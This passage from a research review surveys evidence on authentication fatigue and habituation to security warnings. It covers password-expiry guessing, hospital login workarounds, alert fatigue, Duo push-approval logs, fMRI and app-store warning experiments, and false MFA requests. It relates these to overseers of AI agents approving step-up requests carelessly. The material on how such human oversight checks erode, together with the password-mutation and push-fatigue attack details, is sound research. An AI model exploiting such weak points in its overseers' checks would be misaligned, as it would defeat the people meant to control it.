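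That risk is a reason to use step-up authentication, which passkeys make quick. Single sign-on and passkeys together could therefore remove most of the logins these participants hated but still leave people frequently interrupted, if organisations demand checks more often because they are quicker.

### What people do not notice in themselves

People can record in a diary only the logins they notice. In the NIST diaries, 12 people recorded logins in which a browser or other program had supplied a password they had not memorised. When interviewers asked what tricks participants used to make authentication easier, only three people mentioned this. Steves and colleagues suggest that some people didn't mention stored passwords because the process had become so automatic that they were unaware of it. The researchers also conclude that people authenticate by rote until something goes wrong. Writing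 down each login interrupts this routine, so keeping a diary disturbs the habit that leads to automatic approval.

These studies were also far too small to show whether a heavier burden is linked to more break-ins, and none of them made that comparison. Herley estimated that phishing caught 0.37% of users a year. At that rate, it would take almost 12 years, on average, for one person in a group of 23 to fall for it.

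Users who don't complain about authentication may still be at risk. In a paper for USENIX's Workshop on Security Fatigue (2016), Parkin, Krol, Becker and Sasse argue that conscious attention helps people adapt to new situations but is tiring and prone to error, while simple routines save effort and may lead people to miss cues that call for a different response. If so, the people who find step-up authentication least burdensome may also be the most likely to approve a stranger's request.

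Because of a software fault, one NIST participant's email program asked for credentials five times for no apparent reason. The requests resembled false ones, and the participant correctly dismissed them every time. However, the diary cannot show whether the participant judged each request or had merely learned to close the box.

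## Records from systems in use

Unlike a diary, a computer system records passwords, logins and answers to prompts even when the user doesn't notice them, often for thousands of people over many months. Researchers have seldom studied such systems in real workplaces. Das, Wang and colleagues (2019) reviewed 623 papers in *Evaluating User Perception of Multi-Factor Authentication*, and only 2.4% of them covered how an organisation had introduced multi-factor logins. Most of the useful records come from universities and hospitals, and some concern old passwords or medical reminders rather than requests to authenticate again.

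### Scheduled password changes

Many organisations have made staff change passwords every few months so that a stolen one would soon stop working. Some NIST employees said in interviews that they changed only a character or two each time. *The Security of Modern Password Expiration* (Zhang, Monrose and Reiter, 2010) measured how much such habits help an attacker who has an old password.

Zhang and colleagues obtained records from 10,374 closed accounts at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, where one login opened email, payroll and other services. The university required a new password every three months, with at least eight characters, including a letter, a digit and a symbol. Nobody could reuse a password within a year. Each account had between 4 and 15 successive passwords, stored as *hashes*, which a computer can easily calculate from passwords but cannot easily reverse.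 The researchers therefore had to guess passwords, hash each guess and look for a match. This gave them a usable old password for 7,752 accounts.

For each account, the researchers picked an old password and a later one at random, then tried to guess the later one by making small changes to the old one, such as capitalising a letter, repeating a digit or swapping one symbol for another. Their main set contained 534 changes, which they applied in sequences of up to three. A program learned from four-fifths of the accounts which changes to try first, and they tested it on the remaining fifth.

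In one of their examples, a user replaces "tar!heel1" with "tar!heel2". The change that worked most often was turning the first 1 into a 2, so an attacker who began with it would succeed at the first guess. If that guess had been wrong, the next three changes on the list (2 to 3, 3 to 4 and 4 to 5) would not have applied, because the old password contains none of those digits. The second guess would have been "tar@heel1", which replaces the exclamation mark with the next symbol along the keyboard.

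The program found the later password for 41% of the accounts, in under three seconds each on average. An attacker can guess that fast only when nothing limits the number of guesses, as with a copy of an encrypted file. A login page usually locks after a few wrong attempts, but five guesses were enough for 13% of accounts and ten for 18%. Zhang and colleagues also report breaking 17% of accounts in under five guesses, but that number of guesses is an average across the accounts where a single change worked, not a limit applied to every account.

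Stronger passwords gave less protection than one might expect. When the researchers ranked accounts by password strength, the program succeeded on at least 40% of accounts in each of the three strongest fifths. It succeeded on 63% of accounts whose owners had made such changes before.

The 41% figure excludes about a quarter of the original accounts, mostly because the researchers could not recover any passwords for them. If the program had failed on all of those accounts, its success rate would have been about 31%. But the researchers wrote the list of changes by hand and left out many possibilities, so a more thorough attacker might do better. They had no data from a comparable university without password expiry, so they could not test whether the rule also made people choose weaker passwords in the first place.

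Password expiry adds little security even if people choose an unrelated password every time. Suppose an attacker guesses steadily, fast enough to try every possible password in a year. If the password never changes, the attacker is certain to find it within the year. If the user picks a new random password every three months, the attacker has a one-in-four chance each quarter, so the chance over the year is 1 − (3/4)⁴, or 68%. More frequent changes can't reduce it below about 63%. An attacker who has stolen the password keeps access until the next change, so expiry doesn't prevent damage done on the first day.

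CESG, then the British government's authority on information security, advised against forced password expiry in 2015 because of the inconvenience to users. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) now prohibit systems from requiring periodic password changes, which the previous edition had only advised against. Systems must still force a change if there is evidence that a password has been compromised. The guidelines also keep time limits on sessions, so users must still prove their identity routinely.

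Step-up authentication uses an existing password or passkey, so unlike password expiry, it gives an attacker no new secret to predict. But both can record compliance without showing that the user took care. North Carolina suspended accounts whose owners did not change their passwords, so its records would have shown every active user complying. The university could check that a password was new and contained a symbol, but not that it was hard to derive from the last one, and many users met only the requirements it could check. Similarly, a step-up request can confirm that the user is present, but not that they considered what they were approving.

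### Workarounds in hospitals

Clinicians share computers, move between rooms and get called away mid-task, so they have to log in often and at bad moments. For *Workarounds to Computer Access in Healthcare Organizations* (2015), Koppel, Smith and colleagues interviewed and observed hundreds of medical workers and interviewed 19 security and IT specialists. Their evidence doesn't come from logs, but it shows why logs can be misleading.

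At one hospital, sensors ended a session when nobody was near the computer, and clinicians defeated them by covering them with styrofoam cups. At another, the most junior member of a medical team had to keep pressing the space bar on everyone's keyboard. Some clinicians left themselves logged in for the next person as a "professional courtesy". In each case the system would have recorded an active session without showing who was using it.

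Staff across whole hospital units shared one password for a medical device and taped it to the machine. One software supplier gave users stickers for writing down their username and password and posting them on the monitor. Koppel and colleagues found that such practices often went unnoticed, and that staff often taught them to newcomers as the correct procedure.

A physician complained about a dictation system that timed out after five minutes and took a minute to log back into. The physician estimated that logging in took almost an hour and a half of a 14-hour day. At a minute each, that is about 90 logins, or one every nine or ten minutes, far more than the 23 a day that NIST's employees recorded on average.

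When a patient needs urgent care, the benefit of evading a check is immediate and easy to see, while the harm is uncertain and may come later, to someone else. Emergency room staff wrote the code for a locked supply room on its door because nobody wanted a colleague to forget it when a patient needed something. In Herley's terms, the burden of complying includes the risk to the patient as well as a few seconds of the clinician's time. Koppel similarly calls workarounds "almost always indications of an inefficient system, not a lazy provider" in the University of Pennsylvania's *Penn Sociologist Tackles Electronic Health Records, Cybersecurity and Passwords*.

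But the workarounds can also harm patients. Koppel and colleagues cite earlier research in which doctors ordered drugs for the wrong patient because a colleague had left another patient's record open. In another case, a hospital technician used a physician's PIN to create fake reports. A system that ends sessions too soon can therefore cause the errors it should prevent, because staff respond by keeping sessions open permanently.

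In one of two cases close to step-up authentication, a large city hospital required a doctor's thumbprint on each death certificate. The fingerprint reader recognised only one doctor's thumbprint, so that doctor signed all the certificates, including those for other doctors' patients. Every signature had a valid thumbprint, but the check no longer linked the certificate to the doctor who knew the case.

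In the other case, from the University of Pennsylvania's article, staff copied the barcodes that identify patients and took several patients' barcodes at a time to the medicine refrigerator, instead of bringing each patient to the scanner. This saved walking but defeated a check meant to take place beside each patient. Someone overseeing AI agents could defeat a check in a similar way by leaving a security key in the laptop.

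Koppel and colleagues do not give the share of logins that clinicians evade. They also collected some cases from medical discussion lists, where people are more likely to post striking stories than uneventful ones. Their catalogue shows that clinicians will put considerable effort into avoiding an obstructive check, but it does not show how many interruptions they face before they start.

### Reminders to clinicians

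Medical record systems also interrupt clinicians with reminders about vaccines, screening and tests. Unlike logins, these reminders do not require clinicians to prove who they are, and clinicians can dismiss them and carry on working. But the systems record every response, so researchers can see how responses vary with the number of interruptions.

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) is based on an analysis of three and a half years of records from 112 clinicians at a network of health centres in and around New York City. The clinicians received more than 1.2 million reminders. The median clinician accepted 19.4% of the reminders they received, by clicking "accept" or opening the suggested set of orders.

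Clinicians' acceptance rate was 30% lower, in relative terms, for each additional reminder they received per visit (95% confidence interval 18% to 40%). For example, if clinicians who get two reminders per visit accept 27% of them, those who get three would accept about 19%, and those who get four about 13%.

In the same example, clinicians would accept about the same total number of reminders per visit whether they received two (0.54), three (0.57) or four (0.53), but the total would fall to 0.46 with five. If the relationship is causal, adding a fourth or fifth reminder mostly reduces the attention clinicians give to the first three.

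The link between reminders and acceptance may not be causal, because Ancker and colleagues compared clinicians with one another and did not change the number of reminders. Clinicians with many reminders per visit may have patients with more complicated illnesses, and may have better reasons to postpone a routine test. Ancker and colleagues adjusted for the number of illnesses, but in the same analysis, clinicians who received more drug warnings accepted reminders more often, with a rate almost twice as high for each additional drug warning per visit. They suspect that some unmeasured difference between patients explains this, and such a difference could also distort the 30% figure.

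About a quarter of a typical clinician's reminders had already appeared for the same patient that year. Acceptance was also lower among clinicians who saw more of these repeats, by 10% for every five percentage points. Other things being equal, a clinician for whom 35% of reminders were repeats would accept about a third fewer than one for whom 16.5% were. Clinicians who had dismissed the first reminder dismissed 88% of the later ones, compared with 52% when they had accepted the first. Some of those dismissals were surely sensible, since a patient who refuses a vaccine in March may well refuse it again in May.

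The number of patients or visits a clinician had in a year made no clear difference. This counts against the idea that busy people run out of effort, although an annual total is a poor measure of how tired someone is at a given time. The findings fit reasoned neglect better, because a clinician is less likely to learn anything new from a repeated reminder.

Ancker and colleagues also looked for habituation by following six new reminders month by month. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one of them, a reminder about flu vaccines for people over 65. The decline was probably seasonal, because patients seen late in winter had often already received the vaccine elsewhere.

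This is weak evidence that habituation was absent. Monthly averages could miss a decline over the first few days. The clinicians already received thousands of reminders a year, and habituation can spread to similar stimuli, so they may have partly tuned out a new reminder before it arrived. In an earlier study that Ancker and colleagues cite, responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial did fall, from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

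Bad timing may also have lowered acceptance. The New York system usually showed its reminders when a clinician opened a patient's record. In the interviews reported in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), staff typically said they quickly dismissed alerts at that moment because they had opened the record for another reason.

The fastest way for a clinician to clear a reminder is to dismiss it, so inattention lowers the acceptance rate. An overseer who gets a step-up authentication request can continue fastest by approving it, because refusing stops the agent's work. If extra requests affect attention the same way in both settings, the overseer's approval rate would stay high or even rise, and the log would look normal.

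### Push approvals at universities

University records of two-factor logins are much closer to step-up authentication, and they suggest that people can tolerate a modest number of requests. In *DuoLungo*, Prapty and Tsudik (2026) studied 2,559 people at the University of California, Irvine, almost all of them students, from August 2024 to April 2025. They logged in to a group of shared computers with a password, then approved the login on their phones through Duo, Cisco's widely used authentication service.

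The researchers timed 16,851 push approvals, from when the system accepted the password to when it received the approval. The mean was 9.29 seconds and the median 6.89. A few very slow responses raised the mean, so the researchers dropped the slowest 5%, which lowered the mean to 7.82 seconds and the median to 6.67. Requests expired after a minute, so the timings exclude unanswered requests.

About 4.35% of logins failed at the Duo stage after the person had entered the right password. Of these 1,913 failures, 1,624 were requests that timed out. The log does not record whether the user ignored the request, had left the phone in another room or never received the notification. Another 242 failures came from disabled accounts or from people who had not set Duo up properly, so they do not reflect how users responded to requests.

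Prapty and Tsudik also invited 800 of these people to take a survey, and 57 completed it. Respondents gave Duo an average score of 70 out of 100 on a standard ten-question usability scale, which counts as "good". Most found it easy but annoying. About three-quarters were content with push approvals or found them only somewhat inconvenient, and only four people wanted to get rid of them. Only 7% of those invited took part, so the result is a rough guide to what the other users thought.

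Respondents' annoyance with Duo did not depend on how long approvals took. Those who strongly agreed that Duo was annoying had averaged 7.33 seconds per approval, while those who strongly disagreed had averaged 7.98. Some complained about having to approve logins several times a day, or about not having their phones with them. Of the 25 respondents who had at some point been unable to log in, 16 blamed a missing phone, a problem that faster approvals would not solve.

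*Empirical Measurement of Systemic 2FA Usability* (Reynolds, Samarin and colleagues, 2020) reports similar results from a larger set of records, more than 37 million log events from the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign and the University of California, Berkeley. Both universities had recently made Duo compulsory. More than one login in 20 failed or ended early at the second factor. Most errors took about a minute to resolve, but for a fifth of users, the next successful login after an error usually came hours or days later. Some may have given up on what they were doing, like the NIST employees who postponed emails, while others may have had no further reason to log in.

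Reynolds and colleagues estimated that most users spend only about ten minutes a year on the second factor. They multiplied the number of logins by times from other studies, including 11.8 seconds for a push approval, rather than timing the logins themselves. The 11.8-second figure comes from *A Usability Study of Five Two-Factor Authentication Methods* (Reese, Smith and colleagues, 2019), in which 72 people logged in to a simulated bank almost daily for two weeks.

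The averages are higher than ten minutes because some people log in far more than others. The average at Illinois was 22.7 minutes a year. The paper gives 15.6 minutes for Berkeley, but its total of 37,414 hours, divided among about 105,000 users, comes to 21 minutes. These estimates are based on roughly 90 logins per user per year at each university, or one every four days.

Irvine's logs also show infrequent use, with about 17 correct password entries per person over nine months, or one every 16 days. Most survey respondents said they used Duo once or twice a day, but they were also counting the university's other services, which the logs did not cover. Two-thirds of them also used two-factor logins outside the university. The claim that people tolerate one or two requests a day is therefore based on what 57 people said, while the large logs mostly cover people who face fewer requests than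 that from the recorded systems.

Surveys elsewhere support the same moderate conclusion. Dutson, Allen and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Punish all of us*, surveyed 4,275 students and staff at Brigham Young University a year after the university adopted Duo. Most found it easy to use and felt safer with it, although about half had been locked out of their accounts at least once. Reynolds and colleagues cite a survey at Carnegie Mellon University in which regular users found the burden lighter than they had feared. Prapty and Tsudik note that push approvals had earned usability scores of 81 to 85 in earlier trials, and suggest that Duo scored lower at Irvine because it was compulsory.

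These figures all come from campuses, where most users are young and used to phones, and the users at Irvine were mostly computing students. The requests protected ordinary logins, so a careless approval would rarely have had an immediate and visible consequence. Still, the records are good evidence against the view that any repeated demand for authentication wears people down. A second factor that takes eight seconds once or twice a day does not seem to provoke the evasion that Koppel and colleagues saw in hospitals.

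Extending that finding to an overseer who has to authenticate every five minutes would be risky. At Irvine's average speed, 96 requests in an eight-hour day would take only about twelve and a half minutes in total. The physician with the dictation system logged in about as often, and the interruptions were a serious grievance. But his logins took a minute each, so his case differs from Irvine's in both the length and the frequency of logins, and no university record separates the effects of the two.

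Organisations can often reduce the number of requests by letting a system remember a device. Yet Reynolds and colleagues found that people at Berkeley, where a device could be remembered for 30 days, logged in with the second factor about as often as people at Illinois, where devices were not remembered. Short sessions and separate logins for different services cancelled out much of the benefit. In their simulations, each further extension of the remembered period also saved less than the one before. An organisation that wants to interrupt people less therefore has to consider all its time limits together.

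### The attention behind an approval

Approval times are limited evidence of how carefully people read requests. The fastest approval at Irvine took 1.15 seconds, and a quarter took less than about 4.8 seconds. In that time the request had to reach the phone and the user had to notice it, find the button and press it, which leaves little time for reading. A slow approval doesn't show care, though, because someone whose phone is at the bottom of a bag may take 20 seconds to find it and then approve without reading the request.

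Approvals were quickest on average between three and five in the morning and slowest between five and nine. Students working through the night may have had their phones beside them, or may have been too tired to read the request. The logs fit both explanations because they record only the total delay.

Prapty and Tsudik compared times by hour, field of study and student level, but not by how many requests a person had already answered. A better test of habituation would follow each person from their first request to their hundredth. If approvals became faster with repetition, that could reflect either habituation or practice at unlocking a phone and finding the button, so the test would also need some measure of what people had taken in.

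Refusals are more informative, but the Irvine logs contain only 42 of them, compared with almost 44,000 correct password entries. All 42 may have been slips or changes of mind. The logs also do not record which requests were false, so they cannot be used to calculate what share of false requests users refused.

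## Experiments on repeated security warnings

Researchers based mainly at Brigham Young University in Utah have shown people the same security warnings repeatedly while recording their brain activity, eye movements, mouse movements and decisions. These experiments give a better indication of what people look at before responding than login records, which show how long someone took to approve a request but not what they looked at first. The participants never had to prove who they were, so the results are only indirect evidence about authentication.

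### The first brain scans

Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015), in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, scanned 25 participants with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) while each viewed 560 images. fMRI tracks the changes in blood oxygen that accompany brain activity. The brain's visual regions usually respond less to a picture the person has already seen, an effect called *repetition suppression*. Activity in the participants' visual regions had dropped sharply by the second time a warning appeared, and it kept falling after that. A press report, *Spotted* (2015), describes a large overall drop after 13 exposures.

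Neuroscientists disagree about what causes repetition suppression. Nerve cells may respond weakly for a while after firing, or the brain may predict the picture and so have less to process. Vance and colleagues conclude from recent research that both probably contribute. Prediction is closer to what people usually mean by tuning something out, whereas a briefly weaker response in nerve cells would reveal little about how someone treats a prompt an hour later.

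Anderson and colleagues also designed *polymorphic* warnings, which change their appearance each time. Of twelve variations, four held attention best: adding a symbol, turning the background red, making the box jiggle, and making it grow as it appeared. In *From Warning to Wallpaper* (2016), Anderson, Vance and colleagues then tested these four on 80 people using their own computers, with mouse movements as a stand-in for attention. The changing warnings reduced habituation in this study too.

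In a message to a cryptography mailing list, *fighting designs in habituation since 1883*, Böck (2015) objected that the first study had scanned few people and suspected that nobody had replicated it or preregistered its analysis. These are fair worries about brain imaging, since researchers who examine many regions can find an apparent effect by chance. The basic drop has since appeared in two more samples, although largely the same team collected them.

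In *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects*, Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues (2020) showed 22 people 20 security warnings and 20 ordinary software screenshots six times each, along with 20 other screenshots that appeared only once. Brain activity fell steadily over the six viewings in visual regions and several others, but rose in regions associated with mind wandering. The screenshots shown only once still drew a stronger response than the final repeats in nearly every region, so general tiredness cannot explain the decline.

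Warnings produced more activity than ordinary screenshots in a few brain regions, including one associated with anxiety and fear, but this response also faded with repetition. People therefore seem to habituate even to alarming messages, at least when they know, as these participants did, that the messages are mock-ups.

### Five days in the scanner

A single session cannot show whether a night's rest restores attention, so Vance and colleagues scanned people at the same time each day for five days in a row. They recruited 16 people aged 19 to 29 and dropped one because of a scanner fault. Each day, participants saw 20 warnings four times in the same form and another 20 warnings in four different forms, mixed with 100 images of ordinary software. Each of the 260 images appeared for three seconds while the participant rated how severe its content was.

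An eye tracker counted *fixations*, the short pauses in which the eye takes in detail. People make fewer fixations on a picture they have seen before, even if they don't consciously recognise it, because memory supplies some of what they would otherwise look for. The average number of fixations per viewing of a warning fell by 19%, from 9.1 on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth, and more than half of the drop came by the second day. The scans also showed that activity in the visual regions fell within each day, while activity in the insula, a region associated with arousal, fell from one day to the next.

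Participants' responses to the warnings partly recovered overnight. They made about 0.25 fewer fixations each time a warning reappeared on the same day, a total drop of 0.76 over the four viewings, and regained about 0.37, or roughly half, overnight. The brain scans showed significant recovery on the second, third and fourth days but not the fifth. The eye tracking also suggested that recovery weakened during the week, though the evidence was marginal for the number of fixations and clearer for their total duration. The brain data showed no reliable trend.

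Changing a warning's appearance slowed the decline in fixations but did not stop it. According to the published estimates, it reduced the loss by about a third within a day and about a fifth over the week. It did not improve overnight recovery. Participants also made fewer fixations on the changing warnings from the start, probably because they could not fixate on a warning while it was moving. The eye-tracking data therefore show a slower decline, but do not show that people looked at the changing warnings more overall.

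*What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs*, an earlier report by Vance, Kirwan and colleagues on the same experiment, calls habituation an "obligatory neurobiological response" and contrasts it with wilful carelessness. The scans support the claim that habituation is obligatory, because brain activity fell even though participants kept doing their task. But the scans cannot rule out carelessness in daily life, because participants had nothing to lose and no dangerous action to refuse.

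People can also look at a warning less and still decide well. Someone seeing a warning for the twentieth time has little left to learn from it and may already know to refuse, a possibility Vance and colleagues acknowledge. Participants rated the warnings as more severe than ordinary software messages (3.0 against 2.4 on average), so they could still tell the two apart. To find out whether reduced attention leads to worse decisions, the researchers had to have participants make decisions in response to warnings.

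### Three weeks on people's own phones

For their second experiment, Vance and colleagues built an app store and told students that it had nothing to do with the research team. Each weekday for three weeks, the students chose three of ten unfamiliar apps, installed them on their own Android phones and ranked them. Before each download, a box listed the app's permissions. Some were harmless, such as setting an alarm, but others would have let the app charge purchases to the student's credit card, delete photos, record sound at any time or sell browsing data.

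The instructions told students not to install any app that asked for one of these four risky permissions, and every student had to pass a quiz on them before starting. The risky requests were planted, so the share that students refused was their catch rate. Of the 134 students who began, 102 took part long enough to be counted. Of these, 55 saw a box that always looked the same and 47 saw one that changed. The changing box had 16 versions, half of them animated, and students in that group saw a new set of four every four days.

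| | Catch rate at the start | Catch rate after three weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Same appearance | 87% | 55% |
| Changing appearance | 87% | 76% |

By the end of the three weeks, students with the unchanging box were accepting 45% of the risky apps, compared with 24% for those with the changing box. Students had seen an average of only 4.74 warnings per weekday, or about 71 in total. With the unchanging box, each additional warning lowered the odds of refusing a risky app by about 2.7%. Over 71 warnings, that takes the odds from about eight to one in favour of refusing to nearly even. With the changing box, each warning lowered the odds by about 1.2%.

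After a break of at least a day, the odds of refusing a risky app were about 2.2 times as high. That would undo the loss from nearly 30 warnings, but the estimate is uncertain. It is statistically significant in the one-sided test Vance and colleagues used, but would narrowly miss the conventional threshold in a two-sided test. As in the scanner experiment, changing the warnings' appearance did not improve recovery.

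The decline cannot be due to risky permissions being rare, because 37% of the warnings listed one. Students may have deliberately ignored the warnings, since installing a risky app did them no harm and they could learn that the threat was empty. Vance and colleagues reply that this was equally true of both groups, yet the catch rate stayed much higher with the changing box. Their argument explains the 21-point gap at the end better than the whole decline, because the catch rate also fell 11 points with the changing box. That fall could reflect habituation to the new designs, a sensible conclusion that nothing bad happens, or both.

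Effort may also have influenced the results. A student who refused an app had to pick another, and every app after the first three had a 50% chance of listing a risky permission, so consistently refusing could take longer than accepting everything. The incentives were also unusual, because the instructions warned that students who reviewed too many risky apps might lose their course credit. Even so, this experiment is the most useful of the series for judging approvals, because it measures decisions on people's own devices at a realistic pace.

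A 2007 laboratory study from outside the group, by Brustoloni and Villamarín-Salomón, also supports changing a warning's appearance. According to Vance and colleagues' summary, people ignored a warning less often in risky situations when its buttons moved around. The study does not show why this worked, because it did not measure habituation directly and moving the buttons also disrupts the habit of clicking in one place.

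### When ordinary notifications dull warnings

Most boxes that appear on a screen have nothing to do with security, and designers deliberately make them look alike. In *The Fog of Warnings* (2019), Vance, Eargle and colleagues recruited 600 people online to test whether habituation to these boxes spreads to security warnings.

The participants sorted pictures of Batman into photographs and drawings, with ten seconds for each. After each picture, a box showed their score, and they had to click "continue". Each participant saw one security warning, either after the first picture, before any score boxes, or after the fifteenth, when they had already seen 14. The researchers had led them to believe that the pictures came from outside websites that might be risky.

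Two of the warnings looked much like the score box. One asked to share the user's location and the other to install a browser add-on. Another two looked different. One asked whether to save a program file, and the other whether to open a spreadsheet containing macros, small programs that can carry malicious code. Some participants saw a picture of a yellow duck instead of a warning. If participants had merely grown tired or hasty, their response to the duck should have changed too.

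The figures below are calculated from the published regression estimates. The "before" column is for people who had seen no score boxes, and the "after" column is for people who had seen 14.

| Message | Resembles the score box? | Accepted, before | Accepted, after | Response time, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share location | Yes | 25% | 46% | 4.2 s, 3.1 s |
| Install add-on | Yes | 25% | 39% | 4.9 s, 4.2 s |
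| Save program file | No | 3% | 3% | 4.5 s, 4.0 s |
| Open spreadsheet with macros | No | 13% | 8% | 3.9 s, 3.9 s |
| Duck | No | – | – | 4.2 s, 4.0 s |

People who had clicked through 14 harmless boxes were much more likely to share their location, even though they had never seen that request before. The result for the add-on was in the same direction, but the evidence is weaker because the confidence interval includes no effect. Acceptance did not change reliably for either of the warnings that looked different. People did not respond reliably faster to the duck, which is evidence against simple tiredness as the explanation.

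The evidence that resemblance matters is less consistent on the other measures. The researchers treat the response time for the program file as unchanged, but their figures show a statistically significant fall of about half a second. Mouse speed, which they interpret as a sign of inattention, rose roughly three times as much for the program file as for the location request. The acceptance rates are therefore the best evidence that resemblance matters. The researchers also note that participants may have learned where to click or become absorbed in the sorting task, either of which could make them faster without reducing their attention.

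A journal article with the same main title, *The Fog of Warnings* (2025), reports two field experiments and another fMRI experiment. Habituation again spread from notifications to warnings, but it spread less when the warning looked different or required a different kind of response. According to the article, this spread may occur even when a person can consciously tell the two apart. If so, training people to recognise a security warning would not be enough to protect them. Largely the same team wrote the article, so it extends the earlier work but does not replicate it independently.

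### From warnings to login demands

A person can dismiss a warning and carry on working, but has to complete a login demand before continuing. The accounts clerk therefore has to notice the step-up request, but she can still complete it without noticing the payee or the amount.

People probably overlook those details just as they overlook repeated warnings. The closest evidence is a 2013 experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues, who showed people the same dialog box repeatedly in quick succession and then changed the message inside it. According to Vance and colleagues' summary, only 14% noticed the change immediately. In a 2014 follow-up, showing the box more often cut the proportion who noticed immediately to about a third. A fraudster who has altered the supplier's account number relies on the same kind of oversight, because the box is familiar and only one line in it is wrong.

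A required action can direct attention only to what the action involves. Number matching makes the clerk look at a number that has nothing to do with the payment. If she had to type the last four digits of the payee's account instead, she would have to look at the relevant line, but she might still copy the digits without checking them against the supplier's file.

Habituation should also spread between similar login prompts, and the effect may be even stronger there. The score box and the location request only looked alike and both needed a click, whereas a step-up check may require exactly the same gesture as unlocking the laptop. The 2025 article's finding about different kinds of response suggests reserving one gesture, such as inserting a separate security key, for sensitive actions. That gesture would stay distinctive only while such actions were rare.

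The size of the decline may be different for people overseeing AI agents. Students in the app store were looking for four phrases they had just learned, and more than a third of the boxes contained one. An overseer has to judge whether an unfamiliar action is harmful, and harmful requests may be far rarer, so performance could be worse than 55%. It could also be better, because an overseer may bear some of the loss from a mistake and because authenticating interrupts work more than a tap does. Pausing to authenticate also gives people time to read the request, though they may look at the sensor instead.

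Changing the appearance of a login screen has a drawback that changing a warning does not. People recognise a genuine login screen partly by its familiar look, so if a bank's screen looked different every day, a forged one would seem less suspicious. An organisation could avoid this by keeping the login box the same and varying how it presents the action being approved, for instance by moving or highlighting the amount. These experiments did not measure the risk, because no participant had to distinguish a real prompt from a forgery.

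The results for changing warnings best fit the habituation account, which predicted a benefit that would fade as the changes became familiar. The advantage lasted for three weeks, and every student in the changing group who answered the final survey had noticed the changes. But the catch rate fell by 11 points even though the researchers kept supplying new versions. An overseer who does the job for a year would see all 16 versions many times.

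The prediction about gaps has had a weaker test. A night without warnings restored some attention in the scanner experiment and probably in the phone experiment, but attention still declined from day to day with fewer than five warnings a day. All the participants in the two longer experiments followed the same daily schedule, so neither experiment could compare short gaps with long ones. Davis's finding that rats showed a more lasting decline after widely spaced repetitions has therefore not been tested for security prompts. An organisation choosing between hourly and weekly step-up requests would need an experiment that gave two groups the same number of requests at different intervals, then measured their catch rates after the same period of rest.

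## Tests and incidents with false login requests

Push approval protects an account only if its owner does not approve requests that someone else triggered. Researchers have tested how people respond by planting false requests among genuine ones, and security companies have counted responses in real attacks. This evidence is closer to step-up authentication than the warning experiments are, because people were proving who they were and a careless tap could let an attacker in.

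### Comparing codes on two screens

In one kind of push approval, which NIST no longer accepts, the user compares a code on the login screen with one on the phone before tapping. Jubur, Saxena and Reegu tested this design on 65 people, most of them under 35, in *Usability and Security Analysis of the Compare-and-Confirm Method* (2025).

Each participant created an account on a test site, linked an Android phone to it and practised with four genuine logins. They then logged in 24 times, 12 on a desktop PC with the phone beside it and 12 on the phone alone, where they had to switch between the browser and the approval app. The codes on the login screen and in the app matched in half of the logins, and in the other half, mixed in at random, the researchers planted a mismatch, such as L1BO on the login screen and JX0E on the phone. Participants knew they could deny any request that looked suspicious.

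Participants approved 98.48% of the genuine login requests on the PC and 95.76% on the phone. They also approved about half of the false requests (49.77% on the PC and 49.36% on the phone).

The high approval rate for genuine requests hides this weakness, because someone who approved every request without looking would score 100% on them. If one request in 1,000 were false, these participants would answer correctly 97% of the time, and a firm that measured only overall accuracy would conclude that the method worked well.

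The participants were not guessing, although Jubur and colleagues describe the detection rate as close to chance. Participants denied fewer than 3% of the genuine requests, and would have denied about half if they had been guessing. They probably compared the codes about half the time and otherwise just approved. The averages don't show whether everyone checked some of the time or some people checked every time.

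In a questionnaire afterwards, 41.5% of participants said they had always verified the code, and most of the others said they had checked often or sometimes. Some participants must have overstated how often they checked, because if those who said "always" had done so without error, the others would have caught only about 15% of the false requests.

Code length made no difference. On the PC, participants approved 49.54% of false requests with four-character codes and 50.23% with six-character codes. Extra characters don't help people who compare the codes, because two unrelated codes usually differ at the first character, and they don't help people who skip the comparison.

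Participants took an average of 8.08 seconds to answer a request, whether it was genuine or false, which is close to the time Prapty and Tsudik measured for ordinary push approvals. Jubur and colleagues infer that people did not examine the false requests any more closely. That is probably true, but people can't know a request needs a closer look until they have compared the codes, so the equal times add little evidence beyond the approval rates.

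The experiment may exaggerate carelessness. Participants had created the account minutes earlier and had nothing in it to lose, and 18.6% reported being unsure whether to approve or reject a request. On the other hand, half of the requests were false. If people miss more false requests when these are rare, as in the email experiment described earlier, they could catch an even smaller share at work.

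The participants had started every login themselves, so each false request arrived when they expected a genuine one. This resembles an attack in which someone else logs in at the same moment as the account's owner. The test did not measure how people respond to a request that arrives when they aren't logging in.

### One user in a hundred

Weinert (2022), then Microsoft's director of identity security, wrote in *Defend your users from MFA fatigue attacks* that about 1% of users accept a simple multi-factor authentication (MFA) approval request on the first try. He was referring to approvals that a person can give without entering anything from the login screen, such as by tapping a notification or typing a PIN.

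An attacker needs an employee's password to send them a false login request, but needs only one employee to approve. At a 1% acceptance rate, an attacker who had the passwords of all 5,000 employees at a firm and sent each of them one request would get about 50 approvals. An attacker with 100 passwords would get one approval on average, and would have about a 63% chance of getting at least one if employees responded independently. They may not, because colleagues may share the same training and warn one another.

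Weinert's 1% figure does not show how likely a person is to approve at least one of several requests. If each request had an independent 1% chance of approval, someone who received 20 would have an 18% chance of approving at least one. If 1% of people approved everything and the rest approved nothing, the chance would be 1% however many requests were sent. If irritation built up, the twentieth request might be much more likely to succeed than the first, and the chance could be well above 18%. The figure is compatible with all three patterns. It is best treated as a rough indication, also because Weinert gave no method, so it is unclear how many people Microsoft studied or whether they were logging in at the time.

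*How are attackers trying to bypass MFA*, by Cisco's security research group Talos, draws on 15,000 real attacks with false push requests between June 2023 and May 2024. Users accepted a request in 5% of the attacks. This figure is not directly comparable with Microsoft's 1%, because one attack can involve several requests.

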